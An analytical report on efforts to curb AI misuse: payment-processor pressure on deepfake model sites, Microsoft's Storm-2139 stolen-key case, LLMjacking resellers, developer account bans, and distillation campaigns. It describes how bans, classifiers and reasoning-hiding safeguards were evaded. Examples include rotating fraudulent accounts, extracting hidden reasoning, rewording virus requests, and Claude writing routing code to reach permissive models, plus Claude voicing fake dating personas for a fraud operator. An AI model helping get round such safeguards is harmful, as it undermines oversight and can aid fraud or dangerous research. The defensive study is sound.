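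When Civitai first reported pressure from its card processor, some users began saving models before they could be removed. Their group on the chat service Discord grew to more than 100 members. Civitai removed many models sooner than the group expected, and one member said there were "many thousands" they could not back up. Even so, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, one of the main websites for sharing AI models and tools.

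The ban caused some disruption. One prolific maker of sexual deepfakes complained in a Telegram channel about losing the models ("really affect me"), and Maiberg thought the ban would significantly hamper the trade for a time. It removed a convenient place to search for models of a particular person, and model makers lost a large audience. Old LoRAs may also become less attractive as newer image models appear, because a LoRA generally works only with the family of models it was made for.

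But the original makers could upload their files to other sites, and Maiberg doubted that the ban would slow people down for long. He also pointed out that automated checks would not recognise a model of someone who is not famous. The ban was therefore easier to enforce for celebrities than for classmates and former partners, who are least likely to find out that a model of them exists. None of these reports measured whether people made fewer deepfakes afterwards.

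### Tensor.Art and Pornhub

Many users and model makers moved from Civitai to Tensor.Art, a similar site with a tool for importing Civitai models. In July 2025 payment processors put pressure on Tensor.Art too. It announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic content and models of real celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. 404 Media also reported that Tensor.Art switched off the import tool.

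The payment pressure was more effective than it would have been against Civitai alone, because less than two months after Civitai's ban, one of the most obvious alternatives had stopped accepting much of the same material. The processors need not have pursued it deliberately, as the software company pursued pirates, and may have just reached the same view of two similar customers. The pressure still did not keep the banned models off Hugging Face.

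Both sites were following Pornhub, which removed millions of videos in 2020 after Visa and Mastercard withdrew. Payment Expert describes the withdrawal as the first time major payment networks had cut off a legal business because of allegations about the content it hosted. Pornhub could remove the disputed videos and remain a pornography site, but Civitai says its processors objected to sexual content in general. That may be why banning a few fetishes and models of real people did not restore card payments for the rest of Civitai's content.

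Removing a video is also more useful than removing a model, because anyone who saved a LoRA of a real person can use it to make any number of new images of that person, while a saved video can only be uploaded again.

### The attorneys general's letters

On 22 August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 American states and three territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about sexual deepfakes. They asked each company to describe how it identifies sellers of deepfake tools and content and stops payments to them, and to commit to doing more (State Attorneys General, 2025). They cited the withdrawals from Pornhub and Civitai as examples of payment companies taking action. The National Association of Attorneys General says the same group also wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about their search engines.

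The attorneys general set no deadline and threatened no penalty. They first stressed their respect for the companies' right to free speech, and relied mainly on the companies' own terms of service. But they wanted the companies to look for sellers themselves instead of waiting for complaints. Card networks already did this for CSAM, but deepfake tools would be harder to find because a tool that undresses people in photographs may be sold as an ordinary picture editor.

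Mastercard told Payments Dive that it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated specific cases when it saw or learned of them. This falls short of the active search the attorneys general had asked for, and it covers only unlawful activity. The other five companies did not immediately respond to the publication's questions, though they may have answered the attorneys general privately.

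For Visa's 2026 shareholder meeting, a group called Bowyer Research backed a proposal asking Visa to report on how its payment systems might help people sell deepfake pornography and AI-generated child abuse material. According to Payment Expert, Visa argued that its existing ban on illegal activity was enough.

In May 2026 a coalition of 54 American campaign groups told the attorneys general that payment processors and search companies had ignored their requests. The coalition's letter, published by UltraViolet (2026), gives no figures on card payments to support this. Its evidence is mostly about app stores, where Apple and Google control sales more directly. The Tech Transparency Project, a research group, had found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. The apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and had earned $117 million,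 though some users probably wanted them for other things. Apple removed 27 and Google 31, but Google later reinstated many of them.

### Grok and large platforms

In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, to make sexual images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total at 3 million images, including 23,000 of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation that month, and 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding that it explain how it would stop the images.

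Civitai, by comparison, lost its card processor even though it had tightened its rules. The evidence on X is too thin to conclude that payment companies drop small platforms and spare large ones. In a letter, UltraViolet complains that Apple and Google were still offering Grok and X in their app stores in May 2026 and making money from them. The letter mentions no payment company that withdrew from X, but it was about app stores, so the omission is weak evidence about Visa or Mastercard.

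What a company mainly sells may matter more than its size when payment companies decide whether to drop it. Visa and Mastercard withdrew from Pornhub even though it was very large. Pornhub was a pornography site, and processors evidently saw Civitai as partly one, whereas X is a general social network. There are still good reasons to expect X's size to help protect it. A processor that dropped X would cut off many customers who pay for things unrelated to Grok's images, and would lose the fees on those payments. Dropping Civitai affected far fewer people.

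Cutting off card payments would also have been an indirect way to stop Grok's images, since it would not have affected any images that users could make for free. The attorneys general wrote to xAI, which could act directly by refusing the requests or switching off the feature for everyone.

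## Storm-2139: model access through stolen credentials

A company that finds abuse on its own model can close the account used, but that account may belong to someone other than the abuser. In July 2024, a Microsoft security team noticed that someone had stolen a customer's access code for an image generator and was using it to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the code, but more stolen codes soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

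The codes were API keys for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells cloud access to OpenAI's models. A key is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, and Microsoft treats any request carrying it as the customer's own. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group took keys from several paying customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to produce thousands of harmful images. Microsoft has said the customers left their keys exposed on a public platform, though according to the complaint, the company does not know how the group got all of them.

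### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group it calls Storm-2139 into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote software that sent requests with stolen keys and helped people get around the content filters. Providers adapted the software and sold access to it, often at several levels of service and price. Users typed in the requests, often for sexual images of celebrities.

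The complaint lists six creators and providers and seven users. Four of the users allegedly made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The other three do not seem to have broken Microsoft's content rules, and may just have wanted to use a model at someone else's expense.

A provider could lose a key and stay in business as long as it could get another. Microsoft could cancel only its own keys, and the replacement could be another company's. Microsoft alleges that one member had a version of the software for Google's cloud, along with what looked like stolen Google keys, and that two others could reach several companies' models.

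### A judge instead of a payment company

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024 under laws against computer fraud, copyright and trademark violations, and racketeering. No law required it to sue. The judge let Microsoft seize a website that the company considered essential to the operation, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

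Microsoft needed a court order because it did not supply the website and had no account to close. The complaint argues that the Virginia court had authority over the foreign defendants partly because they used .org and .net addresses, and the organisations that manage those addresses are based in Reston, Virginia.

| | Closure of a payment account | Cancellation of a stolen key | Seizure of the website |
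|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The payment company or bank, under its own rules | Microsoft | A federal judge |
| Evidence | A complaint, often with a test purchase | Requests and images on Microsoft's servers | Microsoft's court filings |
| Time | Seven days under Visa's deadline for CSAM; usually within 30 days for counterfeits | Soon after discovery | Nearly five months from discovery to lawsuit, then three weeks at most |

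Most of the delay came before Microsoft went to court. The judge then moved quickly because the defendants took no part at that stage. Microsoft had filed under seal and didn't yet know their names, so the judge evidently heard only its side. Court review is still a stronger check than a payment company's decision, because someone outside the company has to find the evidence sufficient and the defendants can contest the order later.

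A court can act within days when the facts are simpler. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. About a week later a California judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked until 6 May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only prevented it from restoring access. It was also clear which account to block, because the alleged abuser was the account holder.

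### After the seizure

The website was useful as evidence. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada, a Microsoft lawyer, explains that the company hoped to learn who was behind the service and how they made money. Once the filings were public, some members posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One sender claimed that a single provider had over 3,500 users, but the number may be too high because the sender was trying to get somebody else into trouble.

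On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. In May it said it was referring other people to the police.

There is no sign of a judgment or an arrest in the Storm-2139 case, and Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of its cases up to June 2026, lists neither. The timeline includes prison sentences in Egypt and arrests in Nigeria after similar seizures, so Microsoft would probably have publicised any success here too. Under one of its copyright claims, Microsoft could ask for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Collecting that from defendants in Iran or Vietnam would be difficult.

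Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group's business. But Microsoft also says in its complaint that the group would have kept using the stolen Azure keys after September 2024 if the company had not cancelled and replaced them. Cancelling the keys had therefore apparently stopped much of the abuse on Azure three months before the lawsuit. The seizure probably helped mainly by exposing the people involved and making it harder to resell access.

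Microsoft has published no figures on how many such images people made before and after the seizure. It does report that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after a 2023 action against a seller of fraudulent Microsoft accounts. In a blog post, *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the Storm-2139 lawsuit but doubted that it would matter in the end.

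### The trade in stolen access

By late 2026, some criminals specialised in reselling stolen model access. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, describes attacks in which criminals use a company's access to large language models (LLMs) and the company has to pay for it. Mandiant, Google's security business, had dealt with several such attacks that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

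Google found that some criminals concentrate on breaking in, while others run what it calls "LLM mixers", which pool stolen keys and sell access to the models they unlock. Tredger (2026), in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, reports that one mixer charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Google thinks the service needs stolen keys to make a profit. The mixer passed nearly $1 million in costs to one victim, about what 1,400 customers would pay in a year, so unless it was very popular, the victim lost far more than the mixer earned.

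Okta, which sells sign-in software, describes two smaller losses. A software architect received an unexpected bill of $25,000, and an AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits. Large losses are more likely to make the news, so these cases do not show what a typical victim loses.

The technology news site Techzine reports that average market prices for AI accounts doubled in 2026 and that resellers have offered stolen access at 40% to 60% below retail. Demand is a likelier explanation for the price rise than better security making stolen accounts scarcer, because legitimate access has also become more expensive and Google expects the illegal market to keep growing.

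Resellers need to get paid, which makes them vulnerable in the same way as attack-for-hire sites, or booters. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes a marketplace for stolen access that took PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. Investigators could make a test purchase there and report the PayPal account, as researchers did with booters. Losing PayPal might hurt resellers less, because people who buy stolen AI access to commit other crimes are probably more used to paying in cryptocurrency than the gamers who hired booters.

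### Three weeks with a stolen key

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a case in which the thieves used the stolen access themselves. They were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. During their break-ins, they stole one target's AI keys from companies that supplied its business software. The target could therefore have lost the keys even if it had protected its own copies perfectly.

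An attacker used one of the keys for about three weeks. In that time, the group broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit organisation. One member also worked on a website for selling stolen payment cards.

Three weeks is a very long time for this kind of work. In another attack, the same group went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Visa's seven-day deadline for closing a merchant account would be far too slow here, because a hacker may already have finished by then, whereas closing a shop's account after a week still stops its future sales.

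The group also had ways to find new credentials. One member had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Only some of those would have given access to an AI model, but a thief with that many apps to search may be able to replace a key quickly.

### Cutting off the thief without the customer

Customer identity checks would not have kept Storm-2139 out. Microsoft required Azure customers to give an accurate name, location and contact details, and set criteria for who could use the Azure OpenAI Service. The thieves used the accounts of customers who had already been through this process. Stricter identity checks would help more against accounts opened under false identities.

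Closing the account would stop the thief, but it could also shut down the victim's business, which may rely on the model for customer service or its own product. By contrast, when a bank closes a CSAM seller's account, the account holder is the offender.

Microsoft cancelled the stolen keys and gave the customers new ones. Some AI providers go a little further. According to Okta, when they detect a hijacked account, they automatically log the user out and remove the stored payment card, which limits the bill and lets the customer keep the account.

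Microsoft's normal procedure for misuse also handles stolen keys better than an immediate ban would. Its software looks for harmful requests and patterns of use, and staff may review what it flags. Microsoft then emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. The email warns a guilty customer, but it may also be how an innocent one first learns that a key was stolen. As an exception, Microsoft may suspend the customer if the abuse is severe or repeated, which is also when a thief could do an innocent customer the most harm.

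Good key security makes theft less likely. Microsoft advises customers to check code for keys before publishing it, replace keys regularly and preferably use a sign-in system that gives each person or program only the access it needs. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) summarises Google's advice, which includes limiting each key to particular models and amounts of use.

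A spending limit reduces the value of a stolen key. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says many providers set no limit on use because they do not want to interrupt customers whose needs are hard to predict. They bill for the use later. At $100,000 a day, a thief who went unnoticed for a 30-day billing period could run up $3 million in charges.

Spending limits also make reselling harder. A reseller that wanted $1 million worth of model use could get it all from one key with no limit, but would need keys from 200 customers if each had a limit of $5,000. But a limit low enough to be useful might cut off an honest customer during an unusually busy week.

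A third measure is to look for unusual use, which should be easy to spot in some cases. In several of Google's incidents, the victim had never switched on the AI services that the attackers used, so any request to them was suspicious. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If a thief were running up charges of $100,000 a day, a provider that stopped the theft after an hour would limit the loss to about $4,200.

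Someone who makes a few images or works on one break-in may never reach a spending limit or stand out in a large company's traffic. The provider then has to recognise the abuse from the requests themselves, which is how Microsoft's team first noticed the celebrity images. A stolen key does not prevent this, but it makes the sender harder to identify.

### Who pays for the theft

Banks have long treated card fraud as a theft from their customer. When a bank discovers that a card has been stolen, it cancels the card and issues a new one, and the customer keeps the account. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. For online purchases, card-network rules usually make the merchant bear the loss, but the issuing bank may bear it instead if it confirmed the buyer's identity with an extra check. Merchants and banks therefore have a financial reason to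 look for fraud.

A customer whose API key is stolen is in a much worse position. Under Microsoft's customer agreement, the customer is responsible for any use of its products that breaks the agreement. According to the complaint, the thieves used up balances that customers had paid for. Microsoft helped those customers improve their security, but that help was not a refund. A provider may still cancel a fraudulent bill to keep a customer, but the customer is then relying on a favour rather than a right to a refund.

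If customers have to pay for use of their stolen keys, providers have less reason to offer strict limits or detect theft quickly, and may collect revenue from the stolen use. Making providers pay for all of it would give customers less reason to protect their keys. As a compromise, customers could pay up to a spending limit they choose, and providers could cover anything above it. Providers would then have to offer limits that work, and customers could decide how much risk to accept.

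That would pay for the use of the model, but it would not help anyone the thief used the model to harm. The French retail chain had not lost a key or been billed for tokens, and the celebrities in the Storm-2139 images were not Microsoft's customers in the case.

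## Account bans by model developers, and the resellers that replace banned accounts

Many people who misuse a model don't need stolen keys, because they can open accounts under false names or pay a reseller that has already opened thousands. The developer can close these accounts without cutting off an innocent customer, much as a bank can drop a CSAM seller. But a banned user can get a new account far more easily than the seller can find a new bank.

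### From a flagged request to a ban

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, covert political influence, surveillance, fraud, biological research, conventional weapons and the copying of models. Anthropic acted under its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude.

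Detection usually starts with software. A classifier is a program that recognises a certain kind of request, such as one for help with a dangerous virus, and can block it before the user gets an answer. Other programs look for links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, which suggested that one organisation was spreading its work across them.

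Investigators then try to find out who is behind the accounts. One customer who used Claude to rewrite news stories was running about 70 fake news sites for audiences on six continents. The sites looked independent but used the same hosting, and investigators traced them to a French advertising agency. Staff of Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which route traffic through another country, but told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. In another case, Anthropic got its first lead from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, which reported a Russian who was using Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

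Anthropic then bans the accounts, adds the operation's habits to its detection software, and warns authorities and other companies "where appropriate". OpenAI does much the same. When it found scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet using ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments, it banned their accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

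A developer can sometimes see an operation earlier than a bank or a hosting company. Card networks find a CSAM site once it is selling, whereas Anthropic may see a propaganda campaign while its organisers are still choosing targets and writing the material. But once the material leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies to learn what happened to it.

### What the misuse reports measure

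Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean it reached more people in more places. Anthropic put the French agency's network in Category Two and the radio station in Category Four.

The scale measures how far the material spread before the ban, so it cannot show whether the ban had any effect. An operation may score low because it lost its account early or because it was bad at finding an audience. Anthropic says it stopped the French agency's network early, but by then the network had published at least 8,913 articles. The network ran for at least eleven weeks, since its sites were already posting near-identical stories on 11 September 2025 and the report covers only operations stopped from December onwards.

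OpenAI publishes shorter reports on a few operations at a time. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against building American data centres, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-styled expert institute based in Israel. On 8 October OpenAI announced that it had banned two more groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. It rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

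That operation may not have needed ChatGPT much. It ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be the staff's own research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but mostly to write internal reports to a superior. A ban would have slowed those reports, but the centre and its staff could have carried on.

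In one fraud case, Anthropic reports that a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real users. Anthropic banned the company's Claude accounts but gives no figures for the apps after the ban.

Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, so nobody can use them to estimate the total amount of misuse. It also doesn't give overall figures for how long banned accounts had been active, how many bans were mistakes, or how many banned users came back.

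Some banned users came back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports "recidivism" by a probable Russian influence operation, which was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news went through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expected him to try again after the final ban. A team developing weapon guidance software had already built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude.

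These are only the returns that were detected. Anthropic cannot distinguish a banned user who moves to another company's model from one who has stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators already use different models at different stages of their work, which means many of them could easily find a replacement.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers regularly do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI object when competitors distill their models without permission, and have published more figures on this than on any other kind of misuse.

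In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' unrelated requests.

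When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it within hours, according to Just Security, a site on law and security policy. OpenAI and the American government have described similar activity. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes a White House memo from April 2026 that alleges campaigns through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

Anthropic based its accusations on network addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic said it was highly confident about all three accused companies. In September it named them again, along with four others.

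| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
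| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

DeepSeek and Moonshot are the best available test of whether a ban stops an organisation, because Anthropic had already caught both. Both were still sending traffic months later. DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times the total reported for it in February, and Moonshot's traffic from May to July was nearly seven times its February total. The real growth could be much smaller, because Anthropic may have become better at recognising their traffic and the February figures come without dates.

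Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. The aim was to collect Claude's reasoning (the working a model writes before its final answer), which is especially useful for training. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results in three versions of its own model, Qwen.

When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two pools of accounts, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Unlike the spam pharmacies that spread their payments over several banks, Alibaba only needed more accounts with Anthropic.

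Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Removing a shared reseller could be useful because it would inconvenience several companies at once, though it would not necessarily stop them for long. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, according to Anthropic, and offered outside customers access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to record the customers' exchanges with the models and train on them.

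Other resellers also save transcripts of their customers' exchanges with the model and sell them. SenseTime bought some of its training material this way. A company that buys transcripts does not need an account with the developer, so the developer can ban only the reseller's accounts, and the transcripts already sold remain useful.

### What a banned account costs

A reseller can spread the cost of an account over all the exchanges sent through it before the ban. The February campaigns used 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. If a new account cost $10, an invented figure, replacing it would add only 1.5 cents to each exchange. At $200, it would add 30 cents, or $4.8 million across all 24,000 accounts.

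Developers can also raise the cost per exchange by banning accounts sooner. An account that lasts for 67 exchanges instead of 670 costs ten times as much per exchange. But resellers can respond by sending fewer suspicious requests from each account, which makes each account harder to recognise.

OpenAI first noticed a few suspicious requests of this kind on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000, from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the campaign that day (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). The response to the main surge was fast, but it came almost four weeks after the first suspicious requests. OpenAI was not certain that all the activity came from one group.

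Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation. OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts at once. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article on the same announcement, describes the aim as making distillers collect less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. This is more realistic than trying to keep them out altogether. The weekly numbers alone cannot show whether the bans are working, because they would be high whether OpenAI was clearing out old accounts or resellers were replacing each account as soon as it closed.

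When a developer bans one of a reseller's accounts, the reseller can send the next request through another and give its customer the same model at the same address. The customer may not notice the ban, whereas a booter's customers could see that PayPal was no longer an option.

Resellers can also defraud their customers. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly answered requests with a different model, and stole customers' login details to sell to other resellers. Such fraud might deter more casual buyers than bans do, although a company the size of Alibaba can check what it is getting.

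### Making the answers less useful

Developers can also reduce what a distiller gets from an account. Claude users now see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning. OpenAI found that models trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries.

Distillers then looked for ways to make the models reveal the full text. The operators of the July campaign found one, and OpenAI fixed the flaw they used. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning produced in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

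This protection works on every account, including those that OpenAI has not identified as fraudulent. At a 0.9% success rate, a million attempts could still produce 9,000 usable answers, far fewer than the 229,000 at the old rate. The distiller can also train on final answers and summaries, though these are less useful.

Better protection on one model may send distillers to another. Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable, gave up because the safeguards were spoiling the results, and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose those models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic could have strengthened the safeguards on Opus 4.6, but not on the other company's model.

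### What kind of wrong is it?

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US government's allegations on 9 September 2026. It said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot had not replied to CyberScoop's questions when Johnson's article on the July campaign appeared. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence linking Moonshot to the campaign. OpenAI said it was withholding further details for security reasons.

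Anthropic agrees with the ministry that distillation itself is legitimate, but complains that the companies used false accounts, broke its terms of service and got around its ban on use from China. Some resellers also paid with stolen cards or used stolen keys, which are crimes in themselves. Unlike the sale of CSAM, which no licence could make acceptable, collecting a model's answers does not physically hurt anyone, and a licensed customer could lawfully send many of the same requests.

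Anthropic argues that the copying is dangerous because the new model may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and could then help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This concern about later misuse is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its best product and selling the result cheaply. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* is somewhat sarcastic about the complaints, presumably because AI developers are accused of taking other people's data to train their models.

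Existing American law is poorly suited to these cases. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, explains that prosecutors can rarely reach people overseas under the computer-fraud law. Under trade-secret law, a developer would have to prove a link between the answers taken from its model and the abilities of a competitor's model, which is hard to do. The article reports that by July 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to punish foreign distillers through export controls and sanctions. Such a law is hard to write because it has to leave room for ordinary distillation in research and product development.

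### A grant application

Companies can check files against a list of known CSAM, but there is no equivalent list for requests to a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt is harmless when one customer sends it, and becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of linked accounts.

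Biology is harder because a single request may be both legitimate and dangerous. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks or months of severe pain. The applicants wanted to find and test changes that might help the virus spread or avoid the immune system. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but it can also produce a more harmful virus.

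Investigators could not tell from the text which the applicants wanted. They became more worried because the applicants seemed to be civilian researchers but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and adds that researchers on such a project may not know its final purpose.

The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the linked accounts, helped take down the networks that hid the users' location, and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through other companies.

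The operator then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator had described the task as a way to handle excessive refusals. The classifier had kept Claude from answering the original request, but Anthropic could not stop the researchers from asking a competitor's model. The research went ahead, and Claude later helped edit some of its results, which now described the changes to the virus mostly as losses of function.

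In two other cases, whether the safeguards blocked the work depended on the wording of the request or on the model. A customer of a different reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier did not block the request because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but used only two of the weaker models because the classifiers on the better ones blocked the work. Anthropic thinks the weaker models provided mainly clerical help. The safeguards reduced the quality of the help but did not stop the research.

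Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity from institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned several biologists for using Claude from unsupported countries. A rule based on country is much easier to apply than one based on an experiment's purpose, but it bars cancer researchers along with weapons scientists in unsupported countries and does nothing about weapons scientists in supported ones.

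Even a straightforward fraud can look harmless when judged from the conversation alone. On the Chinese company's dating apps, Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot. Investigators had to examine the apps, the payments and the operator's other software to see that users were paying to talk to people who did not exist.

### Warning other companies

Developers share indicators, the security industry's term for the web addresses, servers, account names and patterns of behaviour that an operation leaves behind. Anthropic sends them to other AI developers, cloud companies, social media platforms and the authorities. OpenAI also shares them with other developers, and reported the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI companies. OpenAI said other models had the same flaw, which gave it reason to report the campaign.

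This can help with detection, as it did in the February campaigns. When Anthropic found that the dating apps also used other developers' models to suggest replies and make pictures, it gave those developers the details. Anthropic says it worked with them to disrupt the operation, but does not say which accounts the other developers closed or when.

A ban at one company does not automatically lead to a ban at another, because each developer decides for itself what to do with a warning. Card networks can fine a bank that keeps a prohibited merchant, but the Frontier Model Forum has no comparable power over its members' customers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on how often its warnings led to a ban elsewhere, or how many people it banned after a tip from the other.

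Companies can easily share a reseller's server address, but the reseller can replace it. The names and payment details of the people behind the accounts would stay useful as evidence for longer, but sharing them raises privacy problems. European data-protection law accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to use personal data, but companies may share only what they need for that purpose.

Sharing evidence from an investigation can expose people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and that Xiaomi gave Claude saved conversations with Xiaomi's own models. The material included names, email addresses and company documents. These people had not chosen to use Claude, and a developer that shared the raw conversations as evidence would expose them a second time.

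Competition law also limits how developers can coordinate bans. An American developer can refuse a customer after reading a competitor's warning, as long as it makes its own decision. An agreement among developers to refuse the same customer is riskier, because a court may see it as an illegal boycott. The risk is greater in distillation cases, where the banned customer may be a rival AI company. Evidence of fake accounts or stolen cards helps, because it gives each developer a good reason to act alone.

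In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA urged AI companies to share more information about distillation. eSecurity Planet reports that they also recommended that companies change a model's responses when they suspect a malicious campaign. This would make the stolen material less useful without alerting the distiller to switch accounts. But if the suspicion were wrong, an honest customer would get worse answers and might never learn why.

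### Checking users first

After its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Everyone else would get a model that refuses the riskiest requests. Scientists who wanted fuller access would have to prove their identity and workplace, and the developer would keep enough data to detect misuse. Anthropic says other developers have taken similar steps.

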